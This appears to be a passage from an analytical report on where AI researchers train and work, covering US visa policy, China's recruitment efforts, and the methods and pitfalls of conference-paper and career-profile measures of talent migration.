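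The result is weak evidence about students who are now deciding whether to come to the United States. Everyone in the sample had already obtained an American visa and published at a top conference, and by 2025 many had been in the country long enough to settle, find a good job and start a family. The sample excluded people who went home before 2019 and people who had never left China.

A stay rate can also remain high while the number of researchers shrinks. A group of 1,000 that loses 2.3 percent a year needs 23 newcomers a year to stay the same size. With no newcomers, the group would fall to 870 after six years, and its stay rate would still be 87 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that fewer of the best Chinese researchers now come to the United States, though they call the evidence limited.

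### How American immigration rules affect who comes and who stays

A foreign student who wants a career in the United States usually needs a student visa, then permission to work after the degree, then a work visa, and finally a green card, which gives permanent residence. A change in the rules at any of these stages can reduce the number of researchers, but how long that takes differs greatly from stage to stage.

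Until 2026, student visas let foreign students stay for as long as it took to finish their degree and any training that followed. The Council of Graduate Schools' *2026 International Flash Survey Brief* (2026) describes a final rule that replaces this with a fixed four-year term. The median computing doctorate takes seven years, so a typical student would have to ask the government for more time before graduating. Of the institutions the council surveyed, 78 percent expected the rule to reduce international applications.

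The expected fall in applications may not happen. At the 63 computing departments that the Computing Research Association follows every year, international doctoral applications rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025. Together, the departments that responded in 2025 received nearly nine international applications for every international offer they made. Applications would have to fall very far before departments struggled to fill their places, although departments could lose some of their best candidates much sooner.

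Enrolment has started to fall, but the figures don't isolate foreign AI students. The 63 departments enrolled 1,714 new computer science doctoral students in 2021 and 1,446 in 2025, including Americans. *Washington Update*, published by FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reports that international enrolment in science and engineering fell by 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, mainly because the number of master's students from India fell by 24 percent.

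After graduating, most foreign graduates rely on Optional Practical Training, which lets them work on a student visa for up to three years. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 58 of the 69 non-citizens who worked in the United States and gave their visa history had used it at some point. CSET warned in 2019 that many graduates would probably have to leave if the government abolished the programme, because no other visa could take its place. The new four-year limit affects people who have already graduated, because the student-visa policy it replaced also covered this training.

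The usual next step is an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026), the United States issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new petitions, and the administration has been in court over it since:

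- In June 2026 a federal judge ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reported.
- In July an appeals court refused to restore it.
- The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rule-making process, with public comments open until September 24, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).
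- In September Trump extended the original order for another year, according to Jacob (2026), in *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*.

By late September 2026, the administration had renewed a fee that the courts had blocked. Pavithran described employers as uncertain about what they would have to pay (*Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). In *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, a critical commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anderson (2026) reported that the administration had also introduced other restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners.

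The H-1B fee probably matters less for foreigners finishing doctorates in the United States than for researchers hired from abroad. In October 2025 immigration officials said that employers would not have to pay it for people already in the country who switched from a student visa to an H-1B. If that exemption survives, the fee will fall mainly on companies hiring from abroad, such as one recruiting someone with a doctorate from Zurich. Large AI companies that pay researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars could afford it, but many start-ups could not. CSET found that fewer than 20 percent of the international AI doctoral graduates in the private sector worked at small companies, compared with more than 40 percent of the Americans, which may reflect the graduates' preferences or the companies'.

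Indians face the longest wait for green cards because the law limits how many people from any one country can receive them each year. In 2019, CSET cited an estimate that an Indian with an AI doctorate entering the queue would wait about 50 years. *High-Skilled Immigration*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, lists growing waits among the factors that could reduce stay rates. People can often keep renewing their H-1B visas while they wait, but this ties them to employers willing to sponsor them.

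Federal data suggest that the green-card queue may drive people away. Among Indians who earned science and engineering doctorates in 2012–15, 86 percent planned to stay in the United States, but 75 percent of the 2012–14 graduates were there about ten years later. Among Chinese graduates of the same years, 83 percent planned to stay and 85 percent were there. The Indians may have left for other reasons, such as better jobs at home. But Shvadron and colleagues interpret earlier research as showing that immigration policy has a large effect on stay rates. That research includes a 2020 study of green-card delays by the economists Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie.

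Changes to work visa and green card rules can affect the number of AI researchers in the United States within a year or two, but the new student-visa rule won't have its full effect on the number of new doctorates until about 2033. For anyone who expects transformative AI before then, the rules for people who already have doctorates matter more.

### China's efforts to bring researchers home

Researchers also have more reason to go to China than they used to. Ten years ago, China had few good options for someone who wanted to work on the most advanced AI. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that Chinese companies and universities have since removed much of that disadvantage. They also describe pressures to leave the United States, including visa delays and espionage-related prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese,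 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

The Chinese government has recruited scientists from abroad for many years. Its most famous programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered money and research posts. Five of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample became professors at leading Chinese universities, the kind of job such programmes support, but Sheehan and Zhuang do not say whether any programme recruited them.

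In October 2025 China added the K visa for young foreign scientists and engineers. *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, notes that applicants do not need a job offer, unlike applicants for the US H-1B visa. The K visa does not directly affect Chinese citizens, who need no visa to go home, but it could matter for people born in China who have become US citizens, since China does not recognise dual nationality.

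China has also tried to stop its experts from leaving. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Such limits may keep experts in China, but they could also deter researchers abroad who fear being unable to leave again.

By mid-2024, these pressures had barely shown up in graduates' plans. In NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*, the share of Chinese graduates in all fields who intended to stay fell from 80.1 percent in 2020 to 73.8 percent in 2021, during the pandemic, and was back at 79.3 percent in 2024. These answers predate Trump's second term, the H-1B fee and the K visa, so they cannot show the effects of the latest policies.

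People also disagree about how much it matters when a foreign graduate leaves. Critics of open admissions argue that American universities are training a rival's workforce. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, replies that the United States keeps many Chinese researchers through their most productive years. Shvadron and colleagues measured part of the loss by tracking which countries' patents cite a graduate's research. American-owned patents accounted for about 70 percent of the patent citations to work that graduates published before they emigrated and about 50 percent for work they published afterwards. The destination country's share rose from 2 to 10 percent. By this measure, the United States loses something when a researcher leaves but still benefits more than the destination country.

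Patents are a poor guide to the most advanced AI. Much of what a researcher at a leading laboratory knows is how to run large training jobs, and laboratories keep a lot of this knowledge secret. If the researcher moves to a rival in another country, the knowledge moves too, without appearing in patent citations.

### Canada, Britain, continental Europe and India

Canada keeps a much smaller share of its computing doctoral graduates than the United States does. In 2025, Canadian departments knew where 73 of their graduates had gone. Of these, 36 (49 percent) stayed in Canada, 21 (29 percent) went to the United States, 10 went to the European Union, 1 went to China and 5 went elsewhere. The departments did not know where another 67 had gone, so the true share who stayed in Canada could be anywhere from 26 to 74 percent. In the other direction, 12 graduates of American universities moved to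 Canada. American departments in the survey produced about fifteen times as many doctorates as Canadian ones, so the 21 graduates who moved to the United States matter far more to Canada than to the United States.

In American surveys, only 55 percent of British citizens completing American doctorates in all fields in 2024 intended to stay in the United States, compared with 67 percent of Germans, 63 percent of French and 60 percent of Italians. Britain also attracts people from elsewhere. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, it was one of the most common workplaces for AI doctorates who had left the United States, along with Singapore, Germany and France. Of the respondents who were asked, 71 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to move to Britain at some point, but this is weak evidence of future moves because the answer involves no commitment.

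Very few Indian graduates of American doctoral programs return to India at first. Only 4 of the 1,472 new computing PhDs with known locations went there in 2025, and 88 percent of Indian graduates in all fields intended to stay in the United States in 2024. If long waits for green cards lead people to leave later, India could gain experienced researchers instead of new graduates, although some would presumably go to Canada or Britain.

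None of these surveys follows people who earned their doctorates in Britain, continental Europe or India. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, for example, would not appear in any of them because he earned his doctorate in Switzerland.

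## How conference papers are turned into measures of national talent

Conference papers can be used to count AI researchers wherever they trained, because leading AI conferences accept work from any country and each paper lists its authors' employers. The best-known measure based on these papers is the Global AI Talent Tracker, started in 2020 by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, which works on relations between the United States and China. The second edition, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), found more top researchers working in the United States than in any other country. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment published a third edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026, which ranked China first.

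### From an accepted paper to a national share

The tracker uses a single conference, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), which is among the most prestigious in AI. Referees accept about a quarter of the papers submitted. In 2022 they accepted 2,671 out of 10,411.

Tracing every author by hand would have been impractical, so MacroPolo's team drew 186 of the accepted papers at random and listed their 867 authors, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. The team searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to find where each author earned a first degree, where they earned or were pursuing their highest degree, and where they worked. It recorded the country of the first degree as the author's "country of origin" and counted graduate students as working at their universities. Finally, it divided each count by the number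 of authors in the sample. In the 2019 sample, 59 percent of the 675 authors, or about 398 people, were at American institutions.

MacroPolo's 7-point margin of error is based on the number of papers, not the number of authors. For a share near one half, the usual formula with 186 papers gives 1.96 × √(0.25/186), or 7.2 points, and a small correction for the size of the conference lowers this to 6.9. Using 867 authors instead would give 3.3 points, which is too small. Co-authors often work in the same building, so once the first author's country is known, the others add little information.

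Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who wrote the third edition, replaced most of the manual searching. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) reports that they used career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions. AI coding tools processed the histories, and people checked the results. The conference had 25,677 authors in 2025. The study covered 10,280 of them, according to the Chinese news article *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026).

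Sampling error is small in a sample of that size, but selection might bias the result. Researchers cannot trace an author with an incomplete profile from first degree to current job, and people who complete their profiles may differ from people who don't. China led by about 6 points among the 40 percent of authors the study covered. If the United States led by a little over 4 points among the other 60 percent, the two countries would be tied overall.

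### Results for 2019, 2022 and 2025

The Economist made its own estimate for 2025 from 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports some of the results, and 凤凰网 gives the share of authors with Chinese first degrees as 51 percent. In the table, the 2019 figures and the 2022 workplace shares come from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the 2022 American first-degree share comes from OODA Loop.

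| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | 10,280 | Almost 4,000 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% | 51% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | About 18% | 13% | – |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 34% | – |

The changes between 2019 and 2022 are too large to be due to chance. Two samples, each with a 7-point margin of error, can differ by about 10 points by chance, but the share working in the United States fell by 17 points and the share working in China rose by 17.

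It is less clear how far the American share fell after 2022, because the third edition revised the earlier figures. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent and the Chinese share rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent. The second edition had put the American share for 2022 at 42 percent. From that figure, the fall is 8 points instead of 12 and only just exceeds the margin of error for 2022. China's rise is about 13 points using either edition's 2022 figure.

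China's rise reflects two changes that the Carnegie Endowment measured between 2022 and 2025. The share of authors with first degrees from China grew from 46 to 57 percent, and the share of that group working in China grew from 57 to 69 percent. Multiplying these shares shows that people who took first degrees in China and worked there made up 26 percent of all authors in 2022 (0.46 × 0.57) and 39 percent in 2025 (0.57 × 0.69). If the share working in China had stayed at 57 percent, the rise would have been about 6 points instead of 13, so the two changes mattered about equally. Almost none of the rise came from foreigners moving to China, since people with first degrees from other countries who worked in China were only about 1 percent of all authors in both years.

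The two estimates for 2025 differ by more than chance would explain. If The Economist drew its 600 papers at random, its margin of error is about 4 points, yet its share of authors with Chinese first degrees is 6 points lower than the other estimate. A likely reason is that authors with complete OpenReview profiles are more often Chinese than other authors, though the two teams may also have classified people differently. In both estimates, about half or more of the authors began their studies in China.

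Some of the tracker's most quotable numbers are its least reliable. The Carnegie Endowment reports that there were 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China, down from 46 in 2022. The second edition found that 38 percent of the researchers at American institutions came from China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That is about 138 of the 867 people in the sample, so a ratio of 46 to 1 implies only three Americans in China. One more American there would have lowered the ratio to 35 to 1.

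The third edition also reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the number of sampled authors who work in each country minus the number who took a first degree there, so they don't measure a single year's migration. For the United States, that is about 3,516 minus 1,340, or roughly 2,180, and rounding in the published percentages explains the remaining difference. Someone who moved to California in 1998 counts toward the 2025 gain, and the figure could stay high for years after people stopped arriving.

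The tracker draws a new sample for each edition rather than following individuals, so a country's share can fall without anyone leaving. This is how the American share could drop so far while 87 of the 100 Chinese researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied stayed at American institutions. Most of the change came from new authors, a growing number of whom had never left China.

### The "most elite" researchers

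NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few for a talk, known as an oral presentation. MacroPolo treats researchers with oral papers as a separate group, the "most elite". In 2022 there were 190 oral papers with 955 authors, few enough for the team to look up everyone, so it reports no margin of error. None is needed to describe where those 955 people worked, but luck also affects which papers referees pick for a talk, so the group is an imprecise guide to who the best researchers are.

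The "most elite" group also became less exclusive, because oral papers rose from 0.5 percent of submissions in 2019 to 1.8 percent in 2022. A change in the group's national make-up between those years could come entirely from this wider selection.

In 2022 the United States was by far the most common workplace for this group. More recent figures from the ICLR conference show a similar American advantage at the top. According to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), Chinese institutions had about 40 percent of author affiliations on poster papers and 30 percent on oral papers, while American institutions had about 30 percent and 40 percent. Only 4 percent of papers became orals. The more selective the measure, the better the United States does:

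| Group | China | US | China relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active AI researchers in a broad publication database | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 |
| ICLR 2026 poster papers, share of affiliations | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| NeurIPS 2025, share of authors | 41% | 34% | 1.2 |
| ICLR 2026 oral papers, share of affiliations | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

The first row comes from Digital Science, a research-data company, as 凤凰网 reports.

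The rows use different units, since an author with two employers adds two affiliations, but this alone does not explain such large differences. MacroPolo noticed the same pattern in citation studies, where China's share of AI research rises as the set of papers grows and the citation threshold falls.

The simplest explanation is that China has more researchers and the United States has more of the very best, but reputation could also play a part. Referees at NeurIPS do not see authors' names, but MacroPolo notes that the most senior chairs do. If those chairs influence which papers get a talk, famous institutions, many of them American, may have an advantage in getting talks that they lack in getting posters.

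### How one paper can produce four different national shares

Most papers have several authors, so anyone who turns papers into national shares has to decide how to divide the credit. Suppose a doctoral student at Stanford writes a paper with her supervisor there and a professor with posts at both Peking University and a company in Seattle. The student is the first author, and the professor gives a Peking University email address.

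| Method | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Full count: one credit for each country on the paper | 50% | 50% |
| Fractional count, splitting the professor between both posts | 83% | 17% |
| Fractional count, placing the professor by email address | 67% | 33% |
| First author only | 100% | 0% |

A full count gives each country a whole credit, so this paper produces two. National totals then add up to more than the number of papers, and countries that often collaborate across borders gain the most. In a fractional count, each of the three authors gets a third of a credit. Splitting the professor's third between the two posts gives China a sixth.

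Counting only first authors avoids dividing credit among co-authors. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, often a student, while the supervisor tends to come last. The method therefore favours countries with many doctoral students and leaves out their supervisors.

MacroPolo ranked institutions with a fractional count and used email addresses to place authors who listed several affiliations. For national shares, it simply counted the people in the sample. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), which covers NeurIPS 2025, counted each institution once per paper. It would have given Stanford, the Seattle company and Peking University one credit each for the example paper.

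These choices may explain why two rankings of the same conference disagree. In the ranking that KrASIA quotes from AI World's data, Tsinghua came first and Google second. The Carnegie Endowment put Peking University first, followed by Tsinghua and the South Korean university KAIST, with Google outside the top three. An employer like Google gains when second affiliations count, because professors work there part-time and students intern there.

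The national totals seem less sensitive to the method. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, reproduces The Economist's count of first authors by workplace at NeurIPS 2025, which found 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States. That is 1.19 first authors in China for every one in the United States, almost exactly the ratio in the Carnegie Endowment's count of all authors.

These counts are harder to turn into percentages because sources disagree on how many papers the conference accepted. KrASIA gives 5,290 and the Carnegie Endowment 5,823, probably because the higher count includes smaller tracks, such as position papers. China's 2,152 first authors are 41 percent of the lower total and 37 percent of the higher. The 37 percent figure matches the workplace share that City AM reports from The Economist, so that share may cover only first authors.

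### Sources of error and their likely direction

MacroPolo assigns researchers a country of origin based on where they earned their first degree, which is only a rough guide to nationality. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan counts as American, and someone who finished college in Beijing but has been a US citizen for decades counts as Chinese. MacroPolo wrote that 42 percent of top researchers in 2022 were "foreign nationals" working in another country, but it had recorded where they earned their degrees, not their citizenship. Far more Chinese students go to American colleges than the reverse, so the method probably understates how many researchers are Chinese by nationality. It also counts Hong Kong as part of China, which raises China's share of both degrees and jobs.

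NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and about four times as many in 2025, so a country's share of papers can fall while its AI workforce grows quickly. If papers divide between countries in the same way as authors, the American contribution grew from the equivalent of about 840 papers to 1,990 while the American share fell from 59 to 34 percent. China's contribution grew from about 160 papers to 2,360. Raw counts, however, can overstate the growth in talent. MIT Technology Review (2024) cited an earlier finding that the number of elite AI researchers of Chinese origin had grown tenfold in a decade, but part of any such increase comes from conferences accepting more papers.

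MacroPolo calls NeurIPS authors the "top ~20%" of researchers, based on the conference's acceptance rate. But accepting a fifth of papers doesn't select the best fifth of researchers, because many good researchers submit nothing in a given year and a weak researcher can be the sixth author of a strong paper. The main argument for using acceptance is that citations have worse problems. Survey articles collect many citations without reporting new results, and groups of researchers can agree to cite one another.

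Counts of conference authors give a first-year doctoral student the same weight as the head of a laboratory. According to City AM, nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30 percent in the West. If those shares applied to NeurIPS authors, removing students would leave China with about 21 percent of the original total and the United States with about 24 percent, putting the United States ahead instead of China. Leaving students out would be a mistake in a forecast several years ahead, because many of them will be running projects by then. In a forecast of the next year or two, counting them equally probably overstates China's strength.

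Chinese names written in different characters often have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, so a database can merge several people into one. This lowers the count of Chinese researchers and creates false moves. If one Wei Zhang publishes in Wuhan and another in Boston, the database may show one person moving between the two cities. The opposite mistake, splitting one person into two, raises the count. Looking people up by hand, or using the profiles they maintain themselves, avoids much of this. In a forerunner of the tracker, MacroPolo (2019) drew 69 people from the 1,087 NeurIPS authors with Chinese surnames, then researched where each came from, since a surname alone cannot distinguish a Tsinghua graduate from a Californian whose grandparents emigrated.

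MacroPolo recorded both the country where each researcher's office is and the country where their employer has its headquarters. The choice between them can change which country gets credit for a paper, as the career of Kaiming He, described by 凤凰网, shows. After a doctorate in Hong Kong, he joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, where he co-wrote the paper on residual networks, by *Nature*'s count the most cited research paper of this century. That paper counts as Chinese if classified by office but American if classified by headquarters. Kaiming He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind, so a count based on email addresses would have to credit one employer and omit the other.

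Paper counts miss many company researchers because frontier laboratories publish only part of their work. For example, two countries might each have 1,000 equally good researchers, with 500 working for companies in the first country, 200 in the second, and the rest at universities. If 20 percent of university researchers but only 7 percent of company researchers had a NeurIPS paper in a given year, the first country would have 135 authors and the second 174. The first would then appear to have 44 percent of the two countries' talent instead of half. The assumed gap in publishing rates is about as large as the drop in publishing that Akcigit and colleagues found among academics who joined companies.

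The bias probably works against the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are. Chinese companies publish a good deal. A researcher from Qwen, the team behind Alibaba's language models, led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to Praas and colleagues. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the conference captures the people most likely to advance the technology. That claim was easier to defend when the leading companies published most of their methods. Some laboratories name contributors in their technical reports, and *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) used these lists to study DeepSeek's researchers directly.

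### Inferring moves from changes of affiliation

Researchers conducting larger studies use databases of millions of papers and infer a move when an author's affiliation changes. They can follow the same people for decades, which the tracker cannot, and cover countries that would contribute only a handful of authors to a conference sample. The databases also include many more people of ordinary ability. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) describes one such count, in which the number of AI researchers in China grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had 3,453, compared with 992 at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba.

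It is hard to tell which changes in affiliation are real moves. Suppose a professor lists Stanford on papers in 2021, both Stanford and Tsinghua during a sabbatical in 2022, and only Stanford again in 2023. A program that reads only the last affiliation on each paper could record a move to China and a move back, although the professor never changed jobs.

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It records a move only when none of the institutions that employ a professor one year still employ them the next, so shared affiliations and courtesy posts don't produce false moves. Among professors matched with OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, it found 12,207 moves by 11,535 people, while another 208,168 professors did not move. The rule misses gradual departures, such as when a professor joins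 a company but keeps a part-time university post. It also leaves out everyone who quits academia, which in AI is one of the moves that matter most.

Shvadron and colleagues' two-year rule for American graduates also filters out sabbaticals, but real moves take longer to detect. Someone who left in 2025 would not show up until papers from 2026 were in the database. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and it can make the latest years of a series show fewer moves than took place.

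Some evidence suggests that a change of country in these databases usually reflects a real change in working life. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) compares researchers' papers before and after such a change. Their collaborators were mostly in their country of origin before the change and mostly in their new country afterwards. Such a clear switch would be unlikely if most of the changes were clerical errors or second affiliations. Citations to their work shifted much less, so counting citations by country would be a poor way to detect moves.

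Which Indian researchers count as emigrants depends on where a measure starts tracking their careers. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) reconstructs the careers of 157,470 researchers in all fields who had published from an Indian institution, and separates those who stayed, those who settled abroad and those who came back. It leaves out a student who takes a first degree in Mumbai and publishes a first paper during a doctorate in California, because none of the student's papers lists an Indian affiliation. The tracker would count the same student as an Indian working in the United States.

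The tracker includes too few Indians to establish whether a growing share of them work in India. MacroPolo reported that nearly all the Indian researchers in its 2019 sample had gone abroad, whereas a fifth of those in the 2022 sample worked in India. Each sample probably contained only a few dozen Indians, so the rise could be due to about ten people. In the third edition, which has a much larger sample, India's share of top researchers was 2 points lower than in 2022, as was the share of Indians working in the United States.

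## How career profiles are turned into measures of migration

Online career profiles cover many company engineers who don't appear in conference papers, and they record job changes that never lead to a publication. Several firms use them to estimate how many AI specialists move between countries. The most quoted result comes from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. It reports that 89 percent fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017, and 80 percent fewer than a year earlier. But the chart behind this claim shows arrivals minus departures, which can fall by 89 percent even if arrivals barely change.

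### Who counts as AI talent

LinkedIn counts members as AI talent if they have listed at least two AI engineering skills or have ever held an AI job, according to Stanford HAI's appendix on its sources. AI jobs include data scientist and machine learning engineer, and members need no degree or publication to qualify. About 0.88 percent of American members qualify. Because members list their own skills, the count also depends on how readily they advertise them. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that AI skills appear on Indian profiles at three times the global average, a difference that may partly reflect how people there write their profiles.

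Zeki, a British data company, looks for people who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. It collects career histories from the open web, buys others from vendors, and has identified 658,000 such people outside China. The group is not especially select, although Stanford HAI calls its members "top AI authors and inventors". Only 42 percent of those in the United States and 19 percent of those in India have a doctorate.

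Zeki counts 48,520 people in Germany as "top" talent. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a brief from the European think tank Interface, finds only about 17,000 AI researchers and engineers there. Interface uses profiles collected by the company Revelio Labs and puts nearly 25,000 people with a basic knowledge of AI and more than 75,000 software and data professionals in two separate tiers. Zeki's count must therefore include many people whom Interface would place in a lower tier or leave out.

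The studies that come closest to tracking AI doctoral graduates use the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview. China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View* covers 10,969 researchers with Chinese affiliations who published at NeurIPS, ICLR or the International Conference on Machine Learning between 2020 and 2025. Like other measures based on papers, it misses many company researchers.

### From a changed profile to a net flow

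When a LinkedIn member changes their location from Paris to London, LinkedIn counts one departure from France and one arrival in Britain. It then adjusts each country's net flow for the country's size:

net flow rate = (arrivals − departures) ÷ all LinkedIn members in the country × 10,000

Dividing by LinkedIn membership makes small countries look like bigger destinations than they are. If two countries each gain 500 AI specialists, one with a million LinkedIn members scores 5 per 10,000 members and one with 100 million scores 0.05. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, lists Luxembourg first in 2025, with 5.23. The United States scored 1.22 but almost certainly gained far more people.

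The rate is also easy to misread because it divides by all LinkedIn members, including nurses and accountants. Only about 88 of every 10,000 American members are AI talent, so a net gain of 1.22 per 10,000 members is about 1.4 percent of the American AI workforce in a year. The data also omit some migrants, such as a student who joins LinkedIn after arriving in California, because their profiles don't record the move.

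Zeki instead takes the location of each job in a person's career history and records a move when the country changes. If the history stops before the present, Zeki assumes the person still lives in the last known country. It then averages the monthly results over 12 months to smooth out short-term swings.

### What fell by 89 percent

The only mobility chart in Stanford HAI's chapter on research shows Zeki's net flow figures for 21 countries. The American figure peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. Neither the chart nor the appendix gives a unit, but it can be inferred from the decimals. All 21 values for 2025 are multiples of 1/12, rounded to two decimals, such as −7.08 for Canada (−85/12) and −16.92 for India (−203/12). Only 12 of the 100 possible two-digit endings fit that pattern, so the values are almost certainly averages of 12 monthly head counts. If so, the United States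 had a net gain of 26 people a month in 2025, or 312 over the year, compared with about 3,895 in 2022.

The 89 percent figure most likely refers to the same series. If so, the American net gain was about 236 people a month in 2017, since a fall of 89 percent from that level ends at 26, the figure for 2025. The 80 percent fall to 26 implies a gain of about 130 a month in 2024. With a gain of about 325 a month in 2022, the net gain would have risen for several years and begun to fall only after 2022.

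Stanford HAI also says that the decline is accelerating. By these estimates, the monthly gain shrank by about 97 people a year between 2022 and 2024 and by 104 in the following year, which is hardly faster. The percentage fall was much steeper in that last year because the starting number was smaller. If the net gain of 26 became a net loss of 26, the fall would be 200 percent.

Net flow can fall because more people leave, even if arrivals do not fall. The arrivals and departures below are invented, but in each case net flow drops from 236 to 26, or by 89 percent.

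| Illustrative case | Arrivals | Departures | Net flow | Change in arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 764 | 236 | – |
| Fewer arrivals and more departures | 900 | 874 | 26 | −10% |
| Fewer arrivals only | 790 | 764 | 26 | −21% |
| More departures only | 1,000 | 974 | 26 | 0% |

Arrivals would have to fall by the full 89 percent only if nobody left in either year. If departures were close to arrivals at the start, a small change in either one would cause a large percentage change in the difference between them. Stanford HAI does not publish arrivals and departures separately, so the chart doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

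Other evidence makes an enormous fall in arrivals look unlikely. The number of highly skilled people who moved between countries fell by 8.5 percent, to about 2.4 million, in the year to August 2025, according to the Center for Global Development's *Global Talent Mobility in 2025*. That figure covers all professions and destinations, and the number of AI specialists moving to the United States may have fallen more sharply. Departures have probably risen. Interface, citing Revelio Labs, reports that the share of US workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3 percent in 2021 to nearly 6 percent in 2025.

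Most news coverage repeated the claim about people moving to the United States, including Fortune (2026), which added that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving. The Next Web (2026) instead wrote that 80 percent of the decline since 2017 had happened in the last year, which the estimates above contradict. The monthly net gain fell by 210 people between 2017 and 2025, and about half of that drop, 104 people, came in the last year.

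### The countries missing from the data

The 21 countries' net flows for 2025 add up to a gain of only four people. Most of these countries are rich and attract specialists from all over the world, so together they should have a clear surplus. The near-zero total suggests that Zeki counts almost only moves between the 21 countries, which cancel out when the net flows are added.

The 21 do not include China, Iran or Taiwan. If this reading is right, a researcher who moves from Beijing to Seattle does not affect the 89 percent figure, so the figure cannot be used to tell whether Chinese researchers have stopped coming. That is a serious gap, because so many of the leading researchers in MacroPolo's American sample had first degrees from China.

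The chart may mainly reflect migration from India. Its scale extends down to −350 to fit India's losses, whereas every other country except the United States stays between −40 and 40. Stanford HAI notes that India's losses shrank sharply near the end of the period, so much of the fall in the American surplus since 2022 is probably due to fewer Indians arriving, more Indians going home, or both.

Weak hiring probably contributed to the decline. In *Is America Losing Its Edge In the Global Race for AI Talent?*, Quinn summarises an earlier Zeki report, which found that the top 15 American AI companies hired more than 3,000 software engineers a month at one point in 2020 but were laying people off after 2023. President Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee came in September 2025, too late to explain most of the decline.

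### Small flows and a large stock

Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, more than four times as many as in India, which ranks second. A net gain of 312 people is 0.14 percent of the US total. Even the peak rate of 3,895 a year would be 1.8 percent.

If the 2022 rate had continued through 2025, the United States would have had about 3,600 more people that year, or 1.6 percent of the stock. Over five years the difference would be about 8 percent. The lower inflow therefore matters little to a forecast for 2027 or 2028 and much more to one for the late 2030s. Head counts could understate the damage if the people who stayed away were unusually good, but the data don't measure how good they were.

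The number of AI specialists in a country is also uncertain. Quinn reports that Zeki counted 322,000 top AI professionals in the United States in 2025, about 100,000 more than Zeki's figure in the AI Index a year later. The country can't have lost a third of its AI specialists in a year when Zeki also recorded a small net gain. Zeki's worldwide total fell too, from 800,000 to 658,000, so it must have changed which people it includes. Comparing the two counts would therefore wrongly suggest that a large number of specialists had left the United States.

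### Moves that nobody has recorded yet

The latest months of any series based on career profiles are the least reliable. People often update their profiles long after changing jobs, especially if they were laid off or took a break. Until they do, Zeki assumes that they have stayed where they were. The same right-censoring affects databases of papers.

Late updates can reduce measured net flow even if actual arrivals and departures have not changed. In the starting case above, 1,000 people arrived and 764 left. If only 60 percent of each group had updated their profiles, the data would show 600 arrivals and 458 departures. Net flow would be 142 instead of 236, an apparent fall of 40 percent. The error could be larger or smaller if one group updates faster than the other.

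Zeki's 12-month average smooths the line but cannot restore the missing moves. LinkedIn appears to date a move from when the location on the profile changes, so someone who moves in October and edits their profile in February would count in the wrong year.

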